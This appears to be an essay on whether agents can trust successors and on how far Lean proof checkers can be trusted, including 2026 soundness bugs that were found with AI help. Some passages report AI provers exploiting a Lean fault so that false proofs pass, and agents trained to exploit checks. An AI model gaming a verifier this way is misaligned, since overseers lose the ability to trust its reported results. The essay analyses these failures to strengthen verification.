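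Fallenstein and Kumar define a copy of the logic HOL inside HOL. Assuming a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, they prove statements of the form "if the inner HOL proves φ, then φ". A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that one cannot reach from smaller sets, either by forming all subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. The inner proofs may not use this assumption. To trust proofs that assume n nested inaccessible cardinals, the outer reasoner has to assume n + 1. Writing LCA(t) for the assumption with t cardinals, their principle is:

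if LCA(t) → φ is provable, then LCA(t + 1) → φ.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and any later versions it permits behave safely for t updates. The current version installs v only with a proof that LCA(t) → Safe(t, v) for every t. Showing that the current version is safe for t + 1 updates requires showing that v is safe for t. The number of assumed cardinals goes up by one while the number of remaining updates goes down by one, so every version can reuse the argument.

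Someone still has to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this holds in a model that set theorists can build if a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a much stronger assumption. Set theorists do study such cardinals, but assuming that enormous infinite sets exist is a strange way to secure one file. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code to automate their reflection proofs and left a working self-modifying system to future work.

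*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) instead changes what an agent has to prove about its successor. If a fixed guard controls each agent's own edits, only successors remain to be checked. An agent counts as acceptable if it makes no outside writes and, whenever it starts a successor, T proves that the successor is acceptable. An agent that starts a successor only when T proves it acceptable can approve a copy of itself, because the second condition becomes "if T proves the successor acceptable, then T proves the successor acceptable".

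The agent has shown that every successor will come with a proof, but not that the proofs are right. People who trust T can infer, one generation at a time, that the successors are actually safe. Payor says others proposed the idea at least 13 years earlier, and calls the method brittle. An agent built this way rejects a successor that searches for a proof that a proof exists, although anyone who trusts T would accept that successor.

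### Self-trust in degrees

Probabilities offer another way to weaken self-trust. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a probability assignment P over mathematical sentences can describe itself almost exactly. For any sentence φ and any rational numbers a and b, it satisfies this rule:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Let L be the sentence "P(L) < 0.5". If P(L) were below 0.5, the rule would make P assign probability 1 to that fact, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, so P(L) would be 0. So P(L) has to be exactly 0.5. P assigns probability 1 to its value for L lying in any small interval around 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to that value being below 0.5. This imprecision prevents the contradiction. The drawbacks are that P never has exact information about its own values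 and that no program can compute P.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a computable method, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as a theorem prover finds more proofs. Its defining property is that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against it while risking only a limited sum. Roughly, if a logical inductor is given that it will later assign a sentence φ a probability above 95%, it now assigns φ a conditional probability of at least 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low.

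The condition about the future must be slightly imprecise. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the present inductor as having only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". Given that the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor gives it a very low probability, but given only that the future probability is extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives it a probability of about 0.5.

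This is a better model of ordinary self-trust than □A → A, since people also expect their later opinions to be better informed without thinking them infallible. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, with no date by which the inductor must be reliable. It also covers only beliefs, so a company would still need to show that an agent with trustworthy beliefs takes safe actions.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

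Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider people who trust an AI system, rather than an agent that trusts a successor. Their system V may answer a question or abstain, and they define three properties:

- V is accurate if it never makes a false claim.
- V is trusted by a group if everyone in the group assumes that V is accurate.
- V is a human-level reasoner if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, V solves it with some probability above zero.

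Their theorem is that no system has all three. In the basic version of the proof, V is deterministic and always finishes. Its task is to decide whether programs halt, and the authors give it one they call the Gödel program:

Ask V whether this program halts. If V answers yes, loop forever. Otherwise, stop.

If V answers yes, the program loops and that answer is false. An accurate V therefore never answers yes, so the program halts. People who trust V can conclude from this reasoning that the program halts, but V can never reach the same answer.

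For systems that are randomized or may run forever, the Gödel program takes as input another program P and a record of a run of V. If the record is genuine and shows V declaring that P always halts, the Gödel program runs P on the same input and returns something different. If V ever declared that the Gödel program always halts, the program could receive itself and the record of that declaration as input, and would then have to return an output different from its own.

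A similar result holds for harmful behavior, provided that V always finishes and does nothing harmful itself. In the workspace example, a script could run V on itself and write outside the workspace only if V certifies it as safe. An accurate V has to abstain, so the script never writes outside the workspace and is safe.

Anyone can prove the conditional statement "if V is accurate, the Gödel program halts", and V may be able to prove it too. The humans conclude that the program halts by adding the premise that V is accurate, which they can do because "trusted" is defined as "assumed accurate". Panigrahy and Sharan allow this trust to come from proofs or from tests, and they accept that it may be mistaken. A human's "provably correct solution" can therefore rest on tests, in which case it is no more certain than those tests.

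If everyone stopped trusting V, the general proof would no longer show that V falls short of human level, even though V's abilities would not have changed. A second AI system that assumed V was accurate could solve the problem as easily as a person can. The theorem is therefore more about the difference between a system and its observers than about the difference between machines and humans. V cannot act on the assumption that it is accurate on this problem, because its answer would make that assumption false.

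In the basic version, observers do not need trust. They can run V on the Gödel program, see it abstain, and conclude that the program stops. Trust only gives them a shorter proof. In the general version, nobody can try every possible record, so they need the assumption of accuracy.

Panigrahy and Sharan emphasize that their result is about the worst case and that V may still solve a vast number of problems. Extending V to handle its Gödel program does not remove the limit, because the extended system has a Gödel program of its own. They also relax accuracy to rough calibration, which requires V's stated probabilities to be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, if V always finishes, it always abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99. For the coding agent, the company could reject any script that calls the verifier and would probably lose few useful scripts.

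### Do real AI systems face the obstacle?

Today's coding agents act without first requiring a formal proof. A trained neural network produces their actions, and its outputs do not form a theory with fixed axioms. The Löbian obstacle therefore does not literally prevent a company from using one model to help build the next, and large-cardinal assumptions will not make that practice safer.

The usual reply is that the problem concerns any reasoner that has to endorse its own future conclusions, and two papers give this some support. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources, so finite computers are not automatically exempt. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the theorem to standard logics of knowledge and belief, which many models of agents in game theory and philosophy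 use. One of these logics, KD45, has an axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction, written □⊥ → ⊥, where □ means "the agent believes". If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. The paper proposes weaker logics that avoid this.

These results still assume a reasoner whose beliefs follow strict logical rules, and a language model that contradicts itself is not such a reasoner. The reply is more convincing as a warning about evidence. If agent 1 approves agent 2 because both reason in the same way, its approval is only as reliable as that way of reasoning, and someone else has to supply the grounds for trusting that reasoning.

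Recent work on tiling has moved toward probabilities. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) treats tiling as the question of when one intelligence can trust another, including when humans can trust AI. In the comments, someone who appears to be Demski gives up on the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and have less suspicious-looking solutions. The commenter would replace a proof about every action with proofs about the system as a whole, and would check what happens when the assumptions behind those proofs are slightly wrong.

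Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026) describes two papers from this program. *Understanding Trust*, which he wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. *Communication & Trust* (2025) assumes that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. The second assumption is closer to the coding agent's situation, where an ordinary file edit might damage the agent's own code.

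*Abram Demski*, a page by the research training program MATS, describes a project that Demski proposed for 2026, in which one logical inductor represents human scientific progress and another represents AI progress. The project would study when one inductor should trust the other. Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling, and that its results were a long way from giving concrete, non-obvious advice about real systems.

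## Proof checkers and the evidence that they can be trusted

An agent that starts a successor only when it has a proof relies on a program to check that proof. The company with the coding agent also relies on one, because the last step of its argument about the file-access guard is Lean's kernel accepting a theorem. If the kernel accepts an invalid proof, the theorem may be false even if the theory behind the kernel is consistent. People found Lean's kernel accepting invalid proofs several times in 2026, often with the help of AI systems.

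### Untrusted search and a small kernel

Proof assistants separate finding a proof, which is hard, from checking it, which is routine. To prove the guard's theorem in Lean, an engineer or a language model writes commands called tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or fill in its tedious parts. The tactics produce a proof term, a formal proof with every step spelled out, which the kernel then checks. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's manual, explains that a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness. At worst, the tactic produces a term that the kernel rejects.

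In Lean, a statement is a type, like "whole number" or "list of names" in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement. Two types can look different and still count as equal, for example when one contains 2 + 2 and the other 4, so the kernel often has to calculate before it can compare them. Users can also declare new kinds of data, called inductive types, such as lists or file paths, and the kernel generates a rule of induction for each one. Several of the 2026 faults were in the code for comparing types and handling inductive types.

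HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), has a kernel of a few hundred lines. Its programming language ensures that only the kernel's functions can create a value of type "theorem", so a tactic must have the kernel apply a rule to obtain a theorem.

One person can read a small kernel in full, and others can write their own versions of it. Carneiro (2024) recounts in *Lean4Lean* that Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel than that of Coq, an older proof assistant now named Rocq, whose users periodically heard of new soundness bugs. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. For Lean 4, the developers added kernel features such as fast arithmetic for large numbers and nested inductive types (types defined using themselves inside other types, such as a folder that contains a list of folders). These changes introduced some soundness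 bugs.

### What remains trusted after a Comparator check

The amount of checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. One reason for this caution, given by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, is that agents trained by reinforcement learning will exploit every shortcut.

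To check a proof written in good faith, an engineer can look for the check marks that the editor shows beside an accepted theorem, then print the list of axioms the theorem depends on. The list shows whether any step is unfinished, because Lean turns such steps into axioms. These checks are too weak for a proof written to deceive, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it. That code could change how Lean reads the theorem's statement or add a theorem that the kernel never checked.

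Lean's developers maintain a tool called Comparator for such cases. Suppose a language model wrote the proof about the guard. The check then goes as follows:

1. An engineer writes a challenge file in a trusted environment. It contains the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but no proof.
2. Comparator builds the model's file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can change on the machine.
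3. Comparator exports the finished proof as data.
4. Outside the sandbox, Comparator checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to those in the challenge file.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Lean has three standard ones: statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any nonempty type, and related elements become equal when one groups them into classes.
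6. It replays the proof from scratch through Lean's kernel, a second checker, or both. The second checker that Comparator supports is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to grade AI attempts at 68 open mathematical problems. A model cannot affect the grading by tampering with its own copy of Lean, because only the source text of its submission leaves its container.

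Adamczewski and Bloom write that a user must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. The Lean manual also lists the soundness of Lean's logic and the correctness of the statement in the challenge file. With two checkers, a user need only assume that no bug or combination of bugs lets the same false proof through both, rather than that each checker is free of bugs.

The official kernel is a C++ program, so its users also rely on a C++ compiler, the operating system and the processor. They rely too on Lean's runtime, which manages memory, and on GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Both have had bugs. A verified compression library ran on a version of the runtime that had one. In August 2026 Lean's developers began to require GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean give unsound results in rare cases. Their portable Linux releases had been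 using version 6.1.2.

Users can enlarge the trusted base further by letting compiled code do a calculation that the kernel would do slowly. Lean records the result as an extra axiom, which Comparator rejects if the user permits only the three standard axioms.

A proof checker cannot fix a theorem that is stated wrongly. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five sets of Lean problems that AI developers use to test their systems. They included several versions of each set, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automatic tools produced 4,833 findings and could mechanically certify the defect in 398 of them, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. The totals count some problems more than once because the versions overlap.

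The company's engineers could easily make one of the mistakes that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose the engineers store the guard's depth counter as a natural number and define a path as "outside" if its counter ever falls below zero. A natural number can't be negative, so no path counts as outside. The theorem "if p lies outside the workspace, then the guard refuses p" is then true even for a guard that refuses nothing, and every sound checker will accept a correct proof of it.

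### Proving a checker correct

Carneiro lists testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as three ways to keep faults out of a proof assistant. He expects little from testing alone because soundness bugs are rare and tend to come from errors the developer didn't anticipate.

A formal verification of a proof checker might show that the checker follows the rules of its theory, so that everything it accepts has a proof in that theory. It might also show that the theory is consistent. A proof assistant can often prove that its own kernel follows the rules, since this is an ordinary claim about a program. Proving consistency requires an assumption from outside the theory, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

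John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used the system in 2006 to verify a model of its own kernel. HOL has an axiom of infinity, which says that infinitely many individuals exist. Without this axiom, one can interpret every HOL type as a finite set. Full HOL can describe all these finite sets, so Harrison needed no further assumption to prove that HOL without the axiom is consistent. To prove full HOL consistent, he added an axiom that supplies a larger, infinite universe. Whenever a collection is smaller than this universe, so is the collection of all its subsets. Every type of ordinary HOL therefore fits inside the universe.

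Harrison's model left out the rules for defining new constants and types. Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens added these in *Self-formalisation of higher-order logic* (2016) and produced a verified implementation of the kernel. They worked in the related proof assistant HOL4 and assumed that a suitable universe of sets exists, which HOL4 cannot prove. *HOL in HOL* (2026) continues this work with machine-checked proofs of soundness, completeness and consistency, with and without the axiom of infinity.

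Kumar and others later built Candle, a version of HOL Light with a soundness proof that extends to its machine code. They compile it with CakeML, a verified compiler, so users do not need to trust an ordinary compiler or runtime. Users still have to trust the assumption about sets, a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system's services, and HOL4, which checked the proofs.

Researchers on the MetaCoq project used Rocq to write and verify a checker for the core of Rocq's own theory. The checker compares expressions by calculating with them, so it might never answer if a calculation could go on forever. The researchers therefore assume strong normalization, which means that every calculation on a well-typed expression ends, whatever order its steps are taken in. This assumption also implies that the theory is consistent. Any proof of a contradiction could be reduced to a simplest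 form, but under the theory's rules no proof in simplest form proves a contradiction. Rocq therefore cannot prove strong normalization for its own full theory, unless it is inconsistent.

Lean's theory lacks some properties that would make such a verification easier. Carneiro showed in his 2019 master's thesis that Lean is consistent if, for every finite n, ZFC, the standard set theory, stays consistent with n inaccessible cardinals added. Inaccessible cardinals are very large infinite sizes, which Fallenstein and Kumar also assumed in their work on self-replacing systems. Lean arranges its types in an endless series of levels, but any one proof uses only finitely many. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the matching set theory as ZFC plus "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals". That single axiom is slightly stronger than Lean needs, because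 set theory with it added could prove Lean consistent.

Carneiro's consistency proof was for Lean 3. It does not apply directly to Lean 4, because nested inductive types and a new rule for comparing structures change the theory. He also found an error in a technical lemma of the thesis, which undermined his proof that an expression has essentially only one type, and he now lists that claim as a conjecture. Consistency can be proved without this claim, but a proof that a Lean checker works correctly requires some form of it.

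Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a complete checker for Lean 4, written in Lean so that its properties can be proved there. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. By the time of his 2024 paper, Carneiro had proved some basic facts about the typing rules and left most of the verification to future work. In the later published version, he reports a correctness proof for parts of the kernel and one soundness bug that the verification uncovered. He then announced the verification of large parts of the checker in *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the abstract of a 2026 POPL talk, which also lists open problems in the theory. Inductive types, especially nested ones, were still among the last areas to formalize in September 2026, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a blog post by formal-methods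 practitioners Max and Thomas.

Lean's own kernel checks Lean4Lean's correctness proofs. Bresolin and Mamino consider instead verifying a Lean kernel in Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant based on set theory. They call this nontrivial because somebody would first have to formalize Carneiro's consistency proof there. Lean users would then rely on Isabelle's kernel, a different program with a different history.

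### The soundness faults of 2026

AI provers benefited from a fault in Lean before anyone had asked them to look for one. In versions before 4.20.0, a fault outside the kernel let a tactic report success without producing a theorem that had passed the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this fault.

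In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from an expert, found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. False is the name both systems give to a contradiction. The comparison came with a caution that the tips for the two systems were unequal, so the result does not show that Lean's kernel was safer.

In July, Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the fault only with code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator runs such code and the kernel in separate processes, so the fault did not affect its users.

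The next fault attracted far more attention. According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It passed Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. These details come from de Moura's account, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had skipped a check in its treatment of nested inductive types. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator alone offered no protection, because it relied on the same kernel.

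The developers then reviewed the kernel more widely. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to improve its soundness or robustness, including the two July fixes. Three of the others fixed further soundness faults, and one dealt with a possible fault. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes to a proof of False, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the patch release of 21 August that first included fixes for these, and its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the regular September release that also included them. In total, the developers fixed eight soundness faults in a month.

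| First fixed in | What failed | Who found it | What protected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | kernel: nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | an up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | kernel (two faults) and module system (one) | not named | Comparator for two, a second checker for the third |
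| 4.33.1, 21 August | kernel: stored results of comparisons | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | kernel: test for whether a term is a statement | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | probably lean4lean; nanoda accepted the bogus proof |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | runtime: memory management | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

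According to the September release notes, Selsam's three faults need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. An engineer who writes an ordinary proof of the guard's theorem is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. That offers little reassurance if the proof was written by a coding agent whose training rewarded it for every theorem the kernel accepted.

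In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that received Lean's blue check marks. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled code and logical definition gave different answers. The firm's researchers found the mismatch while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. The kernel was not faulty here either. Because the proof relied on compiled code, its list of axioms showed an extra entry, and anyone who followed the manual's advice to print that list would have noticed it. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself within five days.

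### Faults of implementation and faults of theory

De Moura called the Collatz fault an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The other faults were also implementation bugs, as far as the release notes describe them. The software accepted something that the theory, as its developers understand it, does not allow, but nobody derived a contradiction from the theory itself.

The rules of a type theory can themselves be faulty. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a theory, related to the one behind Lean, in which the type of all types was a member of itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed that it was inconsistent. Every kernel that correctly implemented the theory, even one written independently, would have accepted proofs of False. The rules had to be changed and every proof that had used them re-examined, whereas after an implementation fault the developers can correct the program and run the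 stored proofs through it again.

The classification of Lean's faults is less certain than it sounds because it assumes an agreed statement of the theory. Thomas, the Lean programmer who co-wrote the September 2026 post, complains that the theory is in practice defined by "whatever the kernel accepts". If no complete written rules exist, people can disagree about whether a surprising result is a bug. Anyone writing a second checker may also have to consult the official kernel to learn what the checker should do, and may copy the kernel's mistakes. Carneiro's lean4lean had the Collatz fault because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code.

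### Does a checker only move the problem?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked formal program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, criticize it, simplify it and use it in their own work. They said formal proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this, so people never come to believe them in the same way.

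Ken Thompson gave another reason for doubt in 1984. He described a compiler modified to recognize the source code of the login program and insert a secret password into the compiled version. The compiler also recognizes its own source code and inserts both modifications whenever someone compiles it. The attacker can then delete the modifications from the source. Inspecting the source of the login program or the compiler will reveal nothing wrong, but each new compiler built with the old one will still contain both modifications. Reading a proof checker's source therefore cannot establish what the running checker does.

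DeMillo and Lipton (2026) combine the two arguments in *The Industrialization of Noise*, written after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, 162 of them with Lean proofs. They argue that to accept one of these proofs, a mathematician has to trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system beneath it. Automation hides these dependencies but does not reduce their number. They add that one false lemma in a shared library could support any number of later results, and that nobody will read enough machine-written proofs to notice.

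The model's reasoning does not belong on the list, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how the model arrived at it. Readers have to trust the translation only where it affects the definitions and the statement. DeMillo and Lipton are right about the rest of the chain, but replacing one object of trust with another can still be worthwhile. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, which no group of referees could read closely. A kernel has thousands of lines, and many people have a reason to study them because every Lean proof depends on them.

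David A. Wheeler proposed a partial answer to Thompson's attack, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler was built faithfully from that source and compilation is deterministic, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A hidden trick would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained a corresponding trick. The test requires only that the second compiler be free of this particular sabotage, so that compiler may have unrelated faults.

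De Moura's defence of Lean also depends on checking proofs with a second, independent kernel. The Collatz file got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda only because each had a different bug, so he concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both kernels up to date. His account contradicts DeMillo and Lipton's claim that nanoda missed the false proof because of "shared architectural blind spots". He says nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's maintainers had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean fault.

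However, two checkers with unrelated bugs do not give two independent chances of catching a bad proof. Somebody had built the Collatz file to pass both checkers. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model he used had seen the report about nanoda. An attacker who knows of one bug in each checker can look for a single file that exploits both, and the rarity of accidental errors is weak evidence of how often that search will succeed.

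One of the bogus proofs that Selsam reported a few weeks later, in August, is a better example for DeMillo and Lipton than the one they chose, because it passed both the official kernel and nanoda. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it. In the Collatz case, lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel and a current nanoda did not. So a second checker helps, but neither nanoda nor lean4lean would have caught the problem in both cases.

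Adding more checkers helps only if they don't all share the same faults. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a page on a site that runs many checkers on the same files, lists at least a dozen checkers for one of the August faults. But some of the site's checkers share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a variant of nanoda that takes a shortcut when comparing proofs. Sonanoda rejected all 49 of the bad test files, but its agreement with nanoda is weak evidence because it inherited much of nanoda's code.

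In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, declined to gloat over Lean's trouble. He pointed out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and that someone might find a terrible one tomorrow.

The argument from 1979 holds up better than the claim about shared blind spots. People examined the Collatz file closely because a disproof of a famous conjecture is astonishing, and they found the explanation within days. A proof that a file-access guard works would surprise nobody. If it exploited a kernel fault, the company would have no particular reason to examine it, and the proof might stay in the assurance case for years.

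Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether people will quickly catch a flawed proof that automated checking accepts. Max wins if, within a year of their post, an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and it still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that it is flawed. Both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI systems. Thomas is betting that examiners would find the flaw sooner, because they can test the exported proof, which contains no executable code, in many ways. For example, if someone writes the faulty declaration from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it.

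The company could run that test on the guard's proof automatically, even if nobody is suspicious. It could also keep the exported proof and check it again whenever the official kernel or nanoda is fixed. A company that did this in July with a false proof like Kumar's would have learned of the problem as soon as it installed either update.

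## From a proof about a model to the system that runs

Suppose every up-to-date checker accepts the proof about the file-access guard, and the Lean definition of "outside" matches what the company means. The company still has to show that the guard running on its server behaves like the one in the Lean file.

This connection is the model-to-system link. Kang and Kim express it by saying that the deployed system can do nothing that the model cannot do. Let M be the set of behaviors that the model allows, and let D be the set of behaviors that the deployed system can produce, described in the same terms. The argument then runs:

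1. No behavior in M violates the specification.
2. D ⊆ M, meaning that every behavior in D is also in M.
3. So no behavior in D violates the specification.

The proof supplies only line 1. Line 2 holds if the model includes everything that actually happens, even if it also allows things that never do.

The guard's engineers could easily break line 2. Suppose their model treats checking a path and writing to it as a single step. On a real computer, other programs can run between the two. The guard finds that a folder is inside the workspace and allows the write, but a program that the agent started earlier then replaces the folder with a link to somewhere else. The write lands outside the workspace, although the theorem about the model is still true.

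The engineers can repair this by changing the model so that any other program may change any link after the check and before the write. The old guard no longer satisfies the theorem, and the engineers can find the fault from the failed proof. They could then build a guard that opens the file without changing it, checks where the opened file is, and only then writes to it.

### Fetzer's objection

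The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that program verification cannot guarantee a program's performance, even in principle, because no proof can settle how a physical machine will behave. He distinguished a program as an abstract algorithm from a program as something that causes a machine to act. People can prove theorems about the algorithm because they stipulate the rules of the abstract machine that runs it, but they know how a physical machine behaves only from experience, which can always mislead them.

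Some computer scientists protested that they had never claimed otherwise. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about the Viper microprocessor, similarly argued in 1989 that designers can prove things about a description of a chip but not about the chip itself.

Fetzer was right that D ⊆ M is an empirical claim. The proof is still useful to engineers because it shows that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the system never violates the specification. If a violation occurs, at least one of the assumptions is false. The guard's engineers would then know to look for a write that bypassed the guard or a file operation that the model lacks, and could rule out a mistake in the guard's path-checking logic. The proof narrows the search much less if one of the assumptions is as broad as "the rest of the machine works as expected".

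### A verified compression library

A test in April 2026 shows both the benefit and the limit. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems says that for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on a programming blog, describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 runs.

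The runs revealed no memory faults in the library's own Lean code, but they revealed one in Lean's runtime, on which every compiled Lean program depends. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault by declaring an enormous size in its header. The theorem could not have covered this fault, because Lean's logic treats an array as a mathematical sequence, which has no reserved memory to overflow.

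The second problem was in lean-zip itself, in the code that reads ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this code. It requested as much memory as the file's header declared and crashed when the machine ran out.

The post compares these results with 2011 tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, which found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end and none in its verified optimization passes. In both cases, the proofs narrowed down where the faults could be. But the round-trip theorem explains only part of lean-zip's record, because it covers files that the library compressed itself, and an attacker would supply some other file. Lean's general rules about array access probably did more to protect the program against such files.

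OpenAI's sandbox of July 2026 also failed at the boundary of what people had checked, because the company had tested it on assumptions that did not match the deployed system.

### What a neural-network verifier proves

Engineers can reason about the guard line by line because people wrote its rules. A neural network's behavior comes from a long calculation with learned numbers, and researchers have built automatic verifiers for such calculations. These verifiers most often check robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's classification.

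Let fₖ(x) be the network's score for class k on the input x. The network chooses the class with the highest score. It is robust at x, with radius ε, if for the correct class t,

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i, and every other class k, fₜ(x′) − fₖ(x′) > 0.

The margin is the difference between the two scores. For an image, the coordinates are pixel values, so the formula means that altering each pixel by at most ε cannot change the classification. A proof at one image covers only images within that small region.

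Suppose the coding agent's company adds a small network that classifies each command as risky or harmless, and blocks the risky ones. The input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the network has two neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

The margin by which "risky" beats "harmless" is m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. The company wants to prove that a command with x = 0.5 stays blocked when x changes by up to 0.5, so m must be positive for every x from 0 to 1.

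The simplest form of bound propagation calculates a range for each neuron and passes the ranges forward. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. These ranges give a lower bound on the margin of 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, so the verifier cannot prove the claim. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest value of h₁, which occurs at x = 0, with the highest value of h₂, which occurs at x = 1, and no single input produces both.

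Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between 0 and 1, h₁ is equal to x, and h₂ never rises above the straight line 0.5x. So

m ≥ x − 0.5x + 0.1 = 0.5x + 0.1 ≥ 0.1,

which proves the claim. In larger networks, straight-line bounds are often too loose. The verifier can then split the problem according to whether a particular neuron's output is zero or positive, find tighter bounds in each case, and keep splitting. This is called branch and bound, and it can take exponentially long.

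A complete verifier will in principle either prove the property or find a counterexample, while an incomplete one may stop without an answer. Both kinds can be sound, but claims of soundness or completeness usually assume exact real arithmetic.

### Rounding errors

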